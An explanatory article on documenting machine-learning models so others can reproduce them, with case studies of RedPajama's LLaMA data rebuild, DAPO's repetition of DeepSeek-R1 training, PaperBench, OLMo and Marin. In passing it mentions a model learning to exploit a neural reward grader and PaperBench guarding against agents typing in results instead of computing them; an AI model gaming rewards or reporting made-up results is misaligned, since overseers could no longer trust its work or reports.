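# Documenting machine-learning systems for reproduction, including models bought from vendors

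## What documentation records, and what it means to reproduce a model

Machine-learning documentation is the written or machine-readable record of a dataset, a model or a system built around a model. Some of it helps users decide whether a model suits a task, and some exists because a regulator or customer wants it. Reproduction requires more documentation than these uses do. To reproduce a result, people outside the original team must repeat the work from the record and get the same or an adequately similar outcome, which is roughly the definition in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024).

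Documenting a model well enough to reproduce it is hard even when one team did all the work. Many organisations now start from a model trained by a vendor, which here means any outside party that supplies a model or a product containing one. Even flawless notes by the buyer can leave out the earlier work, because the vendor holds the records of where the data came from, what the developers tried, and what they dropped and why.

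### How developers make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages, which different companies sometimes carry out. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months to produce a base model. In fine-tuning, they train the base model further on smaller, chosen datasets or reward it for good answers, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other software and deploy it as a system. In this vocabulary, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system made of several models, a chat interface, web access and content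 processing.

At each stage, developers make choices that nobody can read off the finished weights. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes several from the training of SmolLM3, a small open language model. Following earlier research, the team first made computer code 25 percent of its trial data mixture, but cut the share to 10 percent after scores on English tests dropped significantly. Late in pretraining, while extending the length of text the model could handle, the team had to set a number that controls how the model encodes word positions. A value of 10 million slightly improved results on a long-document test but worsened them on short mathematics problems, so the team stayed at 5 million.

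The speech recognisers that Gatere (2026) built for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, described in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, are a good example of decisions made at the later stages. For fine-tuning, Gatere started from a Kenyan Swahili version of an NVIDIA model, which another developer had adapted, and so inherited its fixed set of 13,087 word pieces for spelling every language. Gatere did not compare this with starting from NVIDIA's original, so the size of the effect of that choice is unknown. The test results depend on how mistakes are counted. The Kikuyu model has a word error rate of 42.97 percent, but a character error rate of 7.79 percent if spaces are ignored. In deployment, Gatere had the recogniser process audio in stretches of about 1.12 seconds. A 320-millisecond setting would have responded sooner but would generally have been less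 accurate.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the sheet that accompanies an electronic component. Its questions fall into seven groups: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. The creators answer by hand because the questions are partly meant to make them think. Several questions matter directly to anyone trying to rebuild the data, including whether the creators kept the raw version, whether the cleaning software is available, and whether any outside material the dataset links to will still exist, unchanged, in later years.

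Still, reproduction was only a secondary aim of datasheets. Gebru and colleagues expressly exclude version tracking and provenance (where a dataset came from and everything done to it since) from the datasheet's job. They also don't offer a datasheet as proof of a dataset's contents. They ask teams to describe how they cleaned the data but not why they cleaned it that way, although they do ask for a rationale in a few other places, such as the division into training and test data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using the datasheet to explain why a team filled gaps in a table with the most common value instead of deleting the rows, so that the next user need not work this out. That's sensible advice, but a team could answer every one of the original questions without following it.

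The model card is the corresponding document for a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes a one- to two-page document with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The main part is the test results, broken down by groups such as age or skin type and by conditions such as lighting. The training data section is qualified with "May not be possible to provide in practice", and developers need not reveal proprietary training techniques.

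The paper's two sample cards show what this permits. The card for a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity lists the training data as proprietary and describes it in general terms, naming comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times among the sources. The card for a smile detector names the public face dataset used for fine-tuning and mentions that the network was first pretrained for face recognition, but it identifies neither the pretrained network nor its data. The omission of a base model therefore dates back to the paper that introduced the format. The toxicity example also shows why a card applies to only one version of a model, since the first version of the classifier did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and recommend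 outside audits as well.

Both formats became popular. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each paper and notes that Hugging Face's model-sharing site has adopted model cards. Later formats include the AI bill of materials, which is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system, and the draft templates that Amironesei and Dunietz wrote for the US standards agency NIST in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026).

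### Descriptions, logs and decision records

Datasheets and model cards describe a finished dataset or model. Software can also log a run automatically as it happens, recording the code version, the settings, the hardware, and the random seed, a number that fixes the run's chance elements. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, looked at common logging tools such as MLflow and Weights & Biases. These track versions and settings well but were not designed to record data-cleaning steps or the selection of input variables, so the researchers used a different library to capture those. They then took a simple model, a straight line fitted to data, and rebuilt it in Excel from the saved record. After removing the empty rows, rescaling the input and fitting the line, they got the same line as the original.

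So a good log can be enough to repeat a run. Their long list of what to save includes the person and the date for many steps, but it has no entry for the reason. That belongs in a decision record, a dated note of a choice, the alternatives considered and why the team chose as it did. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep a similar record when they adjust a test between runs, documenting what they changed, why, and how the results moved.

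The restart of SmolLM3 is the clearest example of how much the reason for a change matters. If only the logs survived, they would show a run that stopped after about a trillion tokens (word fragments) of a planned 11 trillion, then a new run from zero with a small edit to the code that sets the random seed. According to Hugging Face, "Nothing in the logs suggested any problems", so an outsider would probably take the edit for routine cleanup.

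The team compared the half-trained model with its smaller predecessor at the same point in training, and the new model was worse. Nearly everything that differed between the two had already been tested. The obvious exception was a technique that splits a model's weights across two chips. The team trained a small model with and without the split, found that the split version learned less well, and traced the fault to the seed, which gave both chips the same random starting numbers. The team expected that carrying on would yield a model no better than the predecessor at almost twice the training cost. The settings include none of this reasoning. A later developer could also use it to see that the edit matters whenever the model is too big for one chip and can otherwise be ignored.

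Developers tend to withhold detailed training records even from generous releases. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) accompanies a 120-billion-parameter model with public weights and training code, but the saved logs, checkpoints and session records are internal evidence. These records establish how the developers produced the weights "at a level finer than the code can express".

### Four levels of reproduction

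*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) classifies reproductions by what the original researchers shared: text alone, text with code, text with data, or all three. This works for an experiment that one group controls. It works less well when a team builds on another organization's base model, because outsiders can still be unable to reproduce the work after the team shares all of its own text, code and data. For bought models, it is more useful to ask how early in the model's development an outsider can begin the reproduction.

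| What the outsider does | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Recomputes results from saved outputs | The model's saved answers, the reference answers and the scoring code |
| Tests the same model again | The identical model; the test questions; the wording of the prompts; the generation settings; the scoring rule |
| Repeats the fine-tuning from the same base model | The identical base model; the fine-tuning data as cleaned; the code, settings and seeds; the rule for choosing among saved versions; suitable hardware |
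| Retrains the base model itself | The pretraining data or a way to rebuild it; the full code; the data mixture and settings at each stage; a record of restarts and mid-run changes; the computing budget |

A claim that two files or two models are identical needs evidence. For a file, the evidence is a hash, a short code computed from the file that shows whether it has changed. For a model on a vendor's servers, the closest equivalent is a pinned version, a named and dated release that the vendor promises not to change.

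The resources needed differ enormously. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a study that trained its own small language models, reports that recomputing the statistics takes minutes on an ordinary processor, testing the models again requires a graphics chip (GPU), and retraining each model takes 10 to 11 hours on one GPU, plus up to six hours to prepare the text. Training SmolLM3 took nearly a month on 384 GPUs. A leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so almost nobody will retrain one, however good the record. Far more people can fine-tune a model. In Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model*, one researcher working from an open recipe repeated the core stages on a single computing node in weeks.

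A release can allow one level of reproduction without allowing the levels before it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* uses models trained with several random seeds, but its release includes the weights for only one seed. For the others, an outsider can recompute the statistics or retrain from the public text, but can't test the original models again. The retrained models would not match the originals exactly, because results are not bit-identical across devices, so someone has to decide beforehand how close a match is required.

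Recomputing a score checks only the arithmetic, so it would not catch a mistaken file of answers. Testing the model again is more informative, but published results rarely include enough detail to do it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing from 96.5 percent of them, such as the prompt template or the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into an answer. Where a developer and an outside party had reported on the same thing, the developers had filled in none of these fields and the outside parties 16.6 percent. For 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time. The missing settings may not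 explain all of these differences, but nobody can check without them.

When documenting fine-tuning, it is easy to forget the rule for choosing among the model versions saved during training. Gatere chose the Kalenjin model using a validation file that contained some rows from the test data, disclosed this, and warned that the resulting 68.74 percent word error rate is not an independent estimate. Someone who repeated the training with a validation file free of test rows might well choose a different version, get a worse score, and wrongly conclude that they had failed to reproduce the training.

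### Three ways a vendor's model enters a system

A buyer who downloads the weights keeps the most options open. The downloaded file stays the same whatever the vendor does next, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that evaluation through a vendor's servers cannot guarantee this. The buyer can recompute results, test the same model again, and repeat any fine-tuning the buyer did. But the buyer cannot retrain the vendor's model without its training data, and *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) names Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma among models whose makers call them open but publish the weights without that data. Repeating any fine-tuning the vendor did before release likewise requires the data used for it. The history of a model can also be split among several parties.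 For the Kikuyu recogniser, Gatere, the developer of the Swahili version, and NVIDIA each hold a different part.

A buyer may instead use the model through an API, which lets the buyer's software send requests to a model on the vendor's or a host's servers. Anyone who has the saved answers can still recompute results from them. The buyer can test the same model again for as long as the vendor offers the pinned version. The buyer cannot retrain the model, but if the vendor sells fine-tuning as a service, the buyer can submit the same data twice. This is at best a partial repetition, because the buyer cannot see the fine-tuning process.

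Sources disagree about whether API access should count as reproducibility. The paper checklist of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which *FedRW* (2025) reprints, accepts "access to a hosted model" as one way to provide it, and for closed models requires only some path to reproducing or verifying the results. The *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* are more cautious, because vendors can silently update a proprietary model or withdraw it. API access seems adequate around the time of publication, but not in the years that follow. If researchers save the full set of answers, recomputation at least remains possible once the model is gone.

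The third route is a finished product with a model inside, such as a hospital's risk score or a coding assistant. The buyer can recompute results from any outputs the product allows them to save. They can also run the same inputs again, but that tests the whole product, not the model alone. If the answers differ from last year's, the cause may be a new model, new instructions to the old model or a new filter on its output, and the buyer can't tell which without the vendor's help. Repeating the fine-tuning or retraining the base model would take data and weights that only the vendor or its supplier has. The buyer can keep a log of inputs, outputs, dates and displayed version numbers while using the product, but nobody can reconstruct that log afterwards.

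## Rebuilding LLaMA's data and DeepSeek-R1's training from their papers

Trying to rebuild a model from its documentation can show what the documentation leaves out. Two teams did this for well-known models whose makers had released the weights and a detailed paper. In 2023, the RedPajama project tried to reconstruct the training data of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. In 2025, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University tried to repeat the training method behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reasons at length before it answers. Both teams had plenty of skill and computing power, but their first attempts scored lower than the originals. The ByteDance team then worked out how to exceed the original's score.

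### What LLaMA's paper left open

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained only on publicly available text. This was unusual for strong models at the time and made a reconstruction look possible. Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages, supplied 67 percent of the text, and C4, an already cleaned extract of the same archive, supplied 15 percent. The other 18 percent came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers on arXiv, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and code on GitHub.

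The LLaMA paper describes each data source in about a paragraph, and some of these paragraphs are precise enough for a competent engineer to follow. For Stack Exchange, Meta kept the 28 largest sites, removed the HTML and sorted the answers by score. Common Crawl is harder to reproduce because the paper does not identify the snapshots used or give the details of the classifier or its cut-off. Meta took five snapshots from between 2017 and 2020 and ran them through CCNet, public software that removes duplicate lines, non-English pages and low-quality text. It then trained a classifier to distinguish pages cited by Wikipedia from random pages, and discarded pages the classifier did not label as cited.

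Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, list six points on which they had to make their own decision.

| Source | What the RedPajama team found unclear | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Which snapshots Meta used | Took one snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023 |
| Common Crawl | How Meta built the classifier | Trained a simple classifier, based on single words, on 300,000 samples |
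| Common Crawl | How high a page had to score | Set the cut-off at 0.25, which left about as much text as Meta had |
| GitHub | Which files counted as low quality | Dropped files with any line over 1,000 characters, lines averaging over 100, under 25 percent letters and digits, too few letters per token, or an unlisted file type |
| Wikipedia | Which edition Meta used | Used the edition of March 20, 2023 |
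| Books | How Meta found duplicates | Used SimHash, a method for spotting nearly identical texts |

Meta did not report the classifier score it used as a cut-off, but it did report how much text each source contributed, so the RedPajama team chose a cut-off that kept about the same amount. This is an imperfect substitute, since two classifiers can keep the same amount of text but different pages.

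Meta's figures also allow a rough check on the other sources. A source's size is its share of the mixture times the 1.4 trillion tokens in LLaMA's longest runs, divided by the number of passes over that source. For GitHub this comes to about 98 billion tokens, while RedPajama's GitHub portion has 59 billion. Some of the difference could come from how each team splits text into tokens. C4 serves as a control because the RedPajama team downloaded it rather than rebuilding it. It comes to 198 billion tokens by Meta's figures and 175 billion by RedPajama's, a difference of about 12 percent. The 40 percent difference for code is harder to explain by tokenization. RedPajama's file filters were probably stricter than Meta's, although token counts for code may also vary more than those for prose.

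Some mismatches occurred even where Meta's paper gave the relevant detail. Touvron and colleagues state that their web snapshots date from 2017 to 2020, but RedPajama's run from 2019 to 2023, so at least three of the five can't match. They also state that their Wikipedia text dates from June to August 2022. Weber and colleagues repeat those dates in their main text, but then list the Wikipedia edition as an uncertainty and use one from March 2023. They also wrongly describe their web snapshots as the first of each year. Common Crawl numbers its snapshots by year and week, and the one they used for 2019 is from week 30.

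Another careful reader would have made a different list. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on another open training set, summarizes Meta's description and includes a point missing from RedPajama's list, that Meta reported no additional language filtering for five of the seven sources.

One of LLaMA's data sources, Books3, has since become unavailable. It was a torrented collection that included books still in copyright, and Meta used it as part of a public dataset called the Pile. The RedPajama team included Books3 at first, then took it down over copyright. The Pile itself also went offline, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). So even a perfect description of LLaMA's data would no longer be enough to rebuild it from the original public sources. Gebru and colleagues were right to include a datasheet question about whether outside material will still exist in later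 years.

### RedPajama's models beside LLaMA

Weber and colleagues tested the reconstructed data by training models on it, including one with 7 billion parameters to compare with LLaMA's smallest. Both were trained on about a trillion tokens. On HELM, a suite of tests, RedPajama's model averaged 43.1 over 16 tasks, compared with 47.2 for LLaMA's.

The team suspects that the gap came from the mismatch in the data and from training on the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit's older chips do not support the number format that modern training relies on for stability, so the team had to use another format. To keep the run stable, they also had to lower the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, from Meta's 0.0003 to 0.00012. They reduced the rate in a straight line over the run, whereas Meta had followed a cosine curve.

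The pattern of scores helps only a little in choosing between these explanations. Weber and colleagues found that their model did worse than LLaMA on tasks that compare the probabilities a model gives to right and wrong answers, and about as well on tasks where the model writes out an answer. In their results, the gap is about 10 points on the four tasks marked with an asterisk, which seem to be the probability tasks, and about 2 points on the other twelve. It isn't obvious why either the data or the chips would produce this pattern.

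The size of the gap is also in some doubt. On a second suite, the LM Evaluation Harness, the two models' averages are almost identical, at 68.8 percent. But LLaMA's average includes a score of 52.5 percent on ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions, for which Touvron and colleagues had reported 72.8 percent. On the other seven tests, LLaMA leads by 2.4 points. It is hard to say which ARC-Easy score to believe without the settings behind both, so it is unclear whether the models differ on this suite.

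Nobody can tell how much of the 4.1-point gap on HELM comes from missing details, RedPajama's own departures or Summit's chips. Training on RedPajama's data with modern chips and Meta's settings might help separate these causes, but it would mean paying for a second full-size run. Only Meta can run the opposite experiment, training on LLaMA's real data under Summit's limits. The reconstruction was still useful as a dataset, because other developers have drawn on it for models such as Snowflake's Arctic, and it doesn't have to match LLaMA's data exactly for that purpose.

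### Repeating DeepSeek-R1's training

LLaMA's paper gave most of its training settings, so the main uncertainty was the data. For DeepSeek-R1, outsiders lacked both training settings and data. In January 2025 DeepSeek-AI published R1's weights and a paper on the method, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but not the training data or code. The paper includes some things that developers usually leave out. It describes approaches that failed, such as grading each step of the model's reasoning, and the reasons they failed. It also explains why DeepSeek-AI checked answers with fixed rules instead of a second neural network, which the model might have learned to exploit. However, it gives the training algorithm as a formula without values for two important settings.

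The method is reinforcement learning, which here means trial and error on questions with checkable answers. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program rewards each one according to whether it is right. The algorithm, GRPO, then works out how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which four are right, and the program gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A limit called the clip discourages changing any token's probability too much at once.

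R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most outsiders to train. But DeepSeek had also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller base model that anyone can download. After more than 10,000 training steps, that model scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat the fine-tuning from the same base model with plain GRPO and got 30 percent. They then added five changes, one at a time.

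| Training method | AIME 2024 score (percent) | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clip limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Drop questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's own run | 47 | |

Two of the changes deal with length. An answer that hits the length limit is cut off and, by default, penalized, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving those answers out of the calculation added 6 points. The gradual penalty added another 3. It starts when an answer passes 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum 4,096 tokens later, so a slightly long answer loses only a little.

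To keep the answers varied, Yu and colleagues raised the upper clip limit from the usual 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower limit unchanged. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to about 1.2 percent before the limit applies, while a token at 90 percent effectively has no ceiling. Common tokens therefore become more common while rare ones stay rare, and the 16 answers soon look nearly identical.

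Plain GRPO also averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so a token in a long answer counts for less than a token in a short one. Weighting all tokens equally added only one point to the score but made training more stable.

The biggest gain came from fixing a problem visible in the formula. If all 16 answers to a question are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model improves. The team discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full of questions with mixed results.

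These gains depend on the order in which the team made the changes, so the one that added 8 points at the end might have added more or less at the beginning. Both teams averaged over repeated attempts at each AIME 2024 question, but with different settings for randomness. The test also has only 30 questions, so the final lead over DeepSeek's model is worth about one question and could easily be noise. The original 17-point deficit is worth about five questions and looks real.

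Yu and colleagues did not reproduce DeepSeek's training. They used their own set of 17,000 mathematics problems, rewritten where necessary so that every answer was a whole number, while DeepSeek had trained on mathematics, code and science. They also needed only half as many training steps. They found a different recipe that gets about the same score, and it isn't possible to tell from their experiments which of the five changes, if any, DeepSeek had also made.

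Hugging Face's Open-R1 project, which also began in January 2025, set out to rebuild the missing data and code in public. Its first step was to have R1 write worked solutions for smaller models to learn from, which made the missing records less important. Anyone with R1's weights can do this. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6 percent on AIME after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on R1's output, compared with 47 percent after reinforcement learning. But a model made this way depends on R1, and making it does not explain how R1 acquired the ability.

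### What DeepSeek disclosed later

More details came out in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. DeepSeek revised its original paper in January 2026, and the revision has an appendix on the same topics.

DeepSeek disclosed that it had set the clip to 10, 50 times the usual 0.2, for the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, and that it considered the setting crucial. At that setting, a token's probability could rise from 1 percent to about 11 percent before the limit applied. Yu and colleagues at ByteDance had found that a looser limit helps, but they raised it only from 0.2 to 0.28. DeepSeek may have used a different value for the Qwen model that scored 47, but the disclosure is still the best evidence from either the LLaMA or the R1 case that a missing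 detail held outsiders back.

The other Greek letter controls a penalty on the model for differing too much from a reference copy. According to the appendix, DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version, which gave the model more room to change. Yu and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by removing the penalty.

DeepSeek also described its data in much more detail. For reinforcement learning it used 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions, 15,000 logic questions and 66,000 general ones, plus smaller sets for bug fixing and harmlessness. For ordinary fine-tuning it used 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics. It published some of the instructions it gave to other models when preparing the data. An outsider could use these details to assemble a dataset with the same size and mix of subjects, much as RedPajama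 did for LLaMA, but the questions would be different.

DeepSeek has not published R1's training data, so readers cannot check its account of where the model's abilities came from. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used output from OpenAI's models to train R1. DeepSeek's researchers told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models.

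### What a shortfall can prove

When a rebuilt model does worse than the original, the original paper is only sometimes to blame. It may be to blame for the problem with the clip, but some of the flaws that Yu and colleagues fixed would have affected anyone who used plain GRPO, and others may have come from their own setup. For example, the number of answers that hit the length limit depends on where a team sets it.

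It can also be hard to tell a missing detail from a rebuilder's mistake. The appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* compares GRPO with an older algorithm, PPO, on a set of mathematics problems. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when its lambda setting was 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but nearly caught up when lambda was 1.0. If a paper reported good results with PPO and didn't mention lambda, an outsider who kept the default would get a poor score and might conclude that the results were wrong. The paper should have given the value, though the outsider should also have tried others.

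A match is easier to interpret than a shortfall. It shows that the published description and the rebuilders' own choices are enough to get the result, though perhaps in a different way. When a rebuild falls short, it would help if the original developers supplied the missing details one at a time to show which of them closed the gap. Neither rebuilding team describes having such help.

### PaperBench and reproduction by AI agents

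The original researchers did help with one test of whether AI can do this work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents, models that can write and run code on their own, to reproduce from scratch 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent receives the paper and a page of clarifications, and it may browse the web but not look at the original code. It has to deliver its own code and a script that regenerates the results. The testers then run the script on a clean machine so they can tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

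Each paper's grading scheme took several weeks to write with one of the paper's authors. The schemes break the 20 papers into 8,316 pass-or-fail requirements, weighted by importance. Some requirements cover whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match the paper's. An agent can therefore earn credit for correct code that it never managed to run, and a reader can see at which stage an attempt failed. A language model grades the attempts because a human expert would need tens of hours for each one. It agreed fairly well with human graders, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

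Although these were prominent papers at a leading conference, Starace and colleagues prepared an addendum for each one, with clarifications from the original researchers. They discuss this under the heading of underspecification. An addendum doesn't prove that a paper has a serious omission, since the addenda also mark parts that the agent can skip. But the agent in PaperBench works from the paper plus the researchers' help, which is more than an ordinary reader gets. The researchers' published code would not have solved the problem either, because it was often incomplete or had bugs.

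In April 2025, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best in the main setup, averaging 21.0 percent. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4 percent after 48 hours, and OpenAI's o1 got 26.6 percent. So even experts who had the clarifications met fewer than half of the requirements in that time, though they might have got much further with another week.

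Those models are long out of date, and more recent scores need careful interpretation. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades the code without running it. It is easier than the full test (o1 scored 43.4 percent on it and 24.4 percent on the full test under the same setup), and scores on the two correlate only weakly. Later work such as *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small subset of Code-Dev. A high score there means that an agent wrote plausible code, which may not reproduce the paper's results.

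*PRBench* (March 2026), a similar test with 30 tasks based on published papers in computational physics, shows why running the code matters. The best agent scored 34 percent overall, and no agent reproduced any paper from start to finish. Several understood the methods moderately well but failed to get the numbers right. Agents have improved since March, so today's best would probably score higher.

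### Whether cheap reproduction makes documentation less necessary

Agents may soon do this kind of work well and at low cost. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt at a paper costs about $400 in model fees, plus $66 for grading. If an agent can try every plausible value of a missing setting, insisting that developers write down every setting may seem wasteful. The ByteDance team's work gives this view some support, since the team closed a 17-point gap without help from DeepSeek.

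The argument works best for small experiments. Each guess about a large model needs its own training run, which is expensive even when labour is cheap. RedPajama's 7-billion-parameter model took 3,072 chips. Touvron and colleagues estimated 21 days on 2,048 chips for the largest LLaMA. Nobody will repeat that for every possible classifier cut-off. A search also needs a target, so the developer still has to document the tests and scores precisely. The trouble with LLaMA's ARC-Easy score shows that even this can go wrong.

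More importantly, people often want to know what the developer did, and a search only finds a recipe that works. A buyer may need to know whether a model's training data included pirated books, the questions from a test it later passed, or output from another company's model. The buyer can't learn this by training a second model to the same score. Some developers publish their data and code along with the model, as with OLMo and Marin, so outsiders can check directly. Otherwise, the answer has to come from the developer's records.

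Agents could also improve those records. Before publishing, a developer could give an agent the draft paper without the code and ask it to list every point where it had to guess. RedPajama's team made such a list, a table of six uncertainties, but only after LLaMA's release. If Meta had seen the list before publishing, it could have settled most of the points in a few sentences.

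## OLMo and Marin: publishing the decisions as well as the model

In 2022, the year before LLaMA, Meta published a much fuller record of another model. It released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, along with its development notes and a day-to-day logbook of the training. According to Meta's *Democratizing access to large scale language models with OPT-175B*, the notes should help other researchers build on the work, and they disclose how much computing and human effort the training took.

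The logbook runs to 114 pages and records how the on-call engineers kept the training going. *OPT-175B*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, uses the published figures to estimate how much time the run lost. At the speed Meta reported, the computation should have taken about 33 days on roughly 1,000 chips. The start and end dates are 63 days apart, and Susan Zhang, one of the developers, gave the length as 56 days, so the run made progress only 52 to 59 percent of the time. The page's author had not searched the logbook for the reason the two lengths differ by a week. The reason may well be there, but finding it would require reading a long diary.

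### What Ai2 publishes with OLMo

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. The latest related family is Olmicro, a set of five base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, released on November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* lists the training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. A companion announcement adds the logs and a set of shorter experiments with the models' architecture. Readers can use those experiments to compare the chosen design with alternatives, which they couldn't do with a finished model alone.

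The larger OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, date from November 2025. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the team, lists the release's contents as full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. OLMo 3 also includes models that Ai2 fine-tuned, so its release covers a level of reproduction that Olmicro's base models do not.

| Level of reproduction | What Ai2 has published | What the outsider must supply |
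|---|---|---|
| Recompute results | Evaluation results | Individual answers, if the results give only totals |
| Test the same model again | Weights and evaluation software | Enough hardware to run the model |
| Repeat the fine-tuning | OLMo 3's base models, fine-tuning data, recipes and checkpoints | Enough hardware to train the model |
| Retrain the base model | Pretraining data, code, logs and checkpoints | For Olmicro's pretraining stage, between 8 GPUs for a day and 128 GPUs for a week |

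Checkpoints also make partial retraining possible. Ai2 saved most of Olmicro's checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, so an outsider can start from one, train to the next and compare the result with the published checkpoint. Someone who retrains a whole model and gets a worse result can use the checkpoints to find roughly where the two runs diverged. The RedPajama team had no such checkpoints to compare against when its model fell short of LLaMA.

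Few developers release this much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Marin's public experiments

Ai2 publishes most of its record when a model is finished, while Marin, a lab that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, publishes its record as the work goes on. For every experiment, Marin opens an issue, a numbered public discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* links many of these issues to a report of the run and a one-line conclusion. The list leaves out experiments without a run or report, so readers have to search the issues to find ideas that the team dropped early.

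One entry concerns an 8-billion-parameter model whose logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, grew out of control late in training. Marin's team concluded that a small penalty called z-loss could mitigate this, and then used it throughout the last stage of training its 32-billion-parameter model. For a 535-billion-parameter model in 2026, the team tried leaving the penalty out, saw training become unstable on long runs, and put it back. A newcomer can follow this setting through three models and find the reason for each decision.

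*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) collects such reasons for the largest model, with issue numbers. For example, Marin applied a particular optimization method to most of the model but not to the embedding, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Including the embedding had looked fine at the normal learning rate, where the largest spike in its gradient (which determines how training changes the weights) was about 6 times the median. The largest spike was about 60 times the median at a 20 percent higher rate and about 700 times at a 40 percent higher rate. Anyone who tested only the normal rate could reasonably conclude that the exception was unnecessary.

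Marin also publishes a forecast before each of its big runs. The forecast keeps the team from deciding afterwards what counts as success, and a run that drifts from it may have a bug. Dial reports that two earlier models, with 129 billion and 67 billion parameters, finished within 1 percent of their targets.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a prediction of the model's score on a standard benchmark, extrapolated from runs 300 times smaller. Open Athena, the non-profit that now employs Marin's full-time engineers, called the prediction a lower bound because the team meant to keep improving the model during the run. Dial's chart of the training marks changes to the data mixture and to how the chips exchange data. These changes make the prediction a weaker test than the earlier ones, because a better score than predicted could mean either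 that they helped or that the forecast was too cautious.

### From loss spikes to QK-Norm

The best-documented decision is one Marin had to make halfway through training its 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Marin's retrospective describes it in detail and points to the issues that record the attempted fixes.

The team began with the architecture of Meta's Llama models. It considered adding QK-Norm, a technique that makes training more stable, but an 8-billion-parameter model and a trial run at 70 billion had both been stable without it. Each token in a language model has a "query" and a "key", and the product of one token's query and another's key determines how much the second token influences the first. Very large products can destabilize training, so QK-Norm rescales the queries and keys before they are multiplied.

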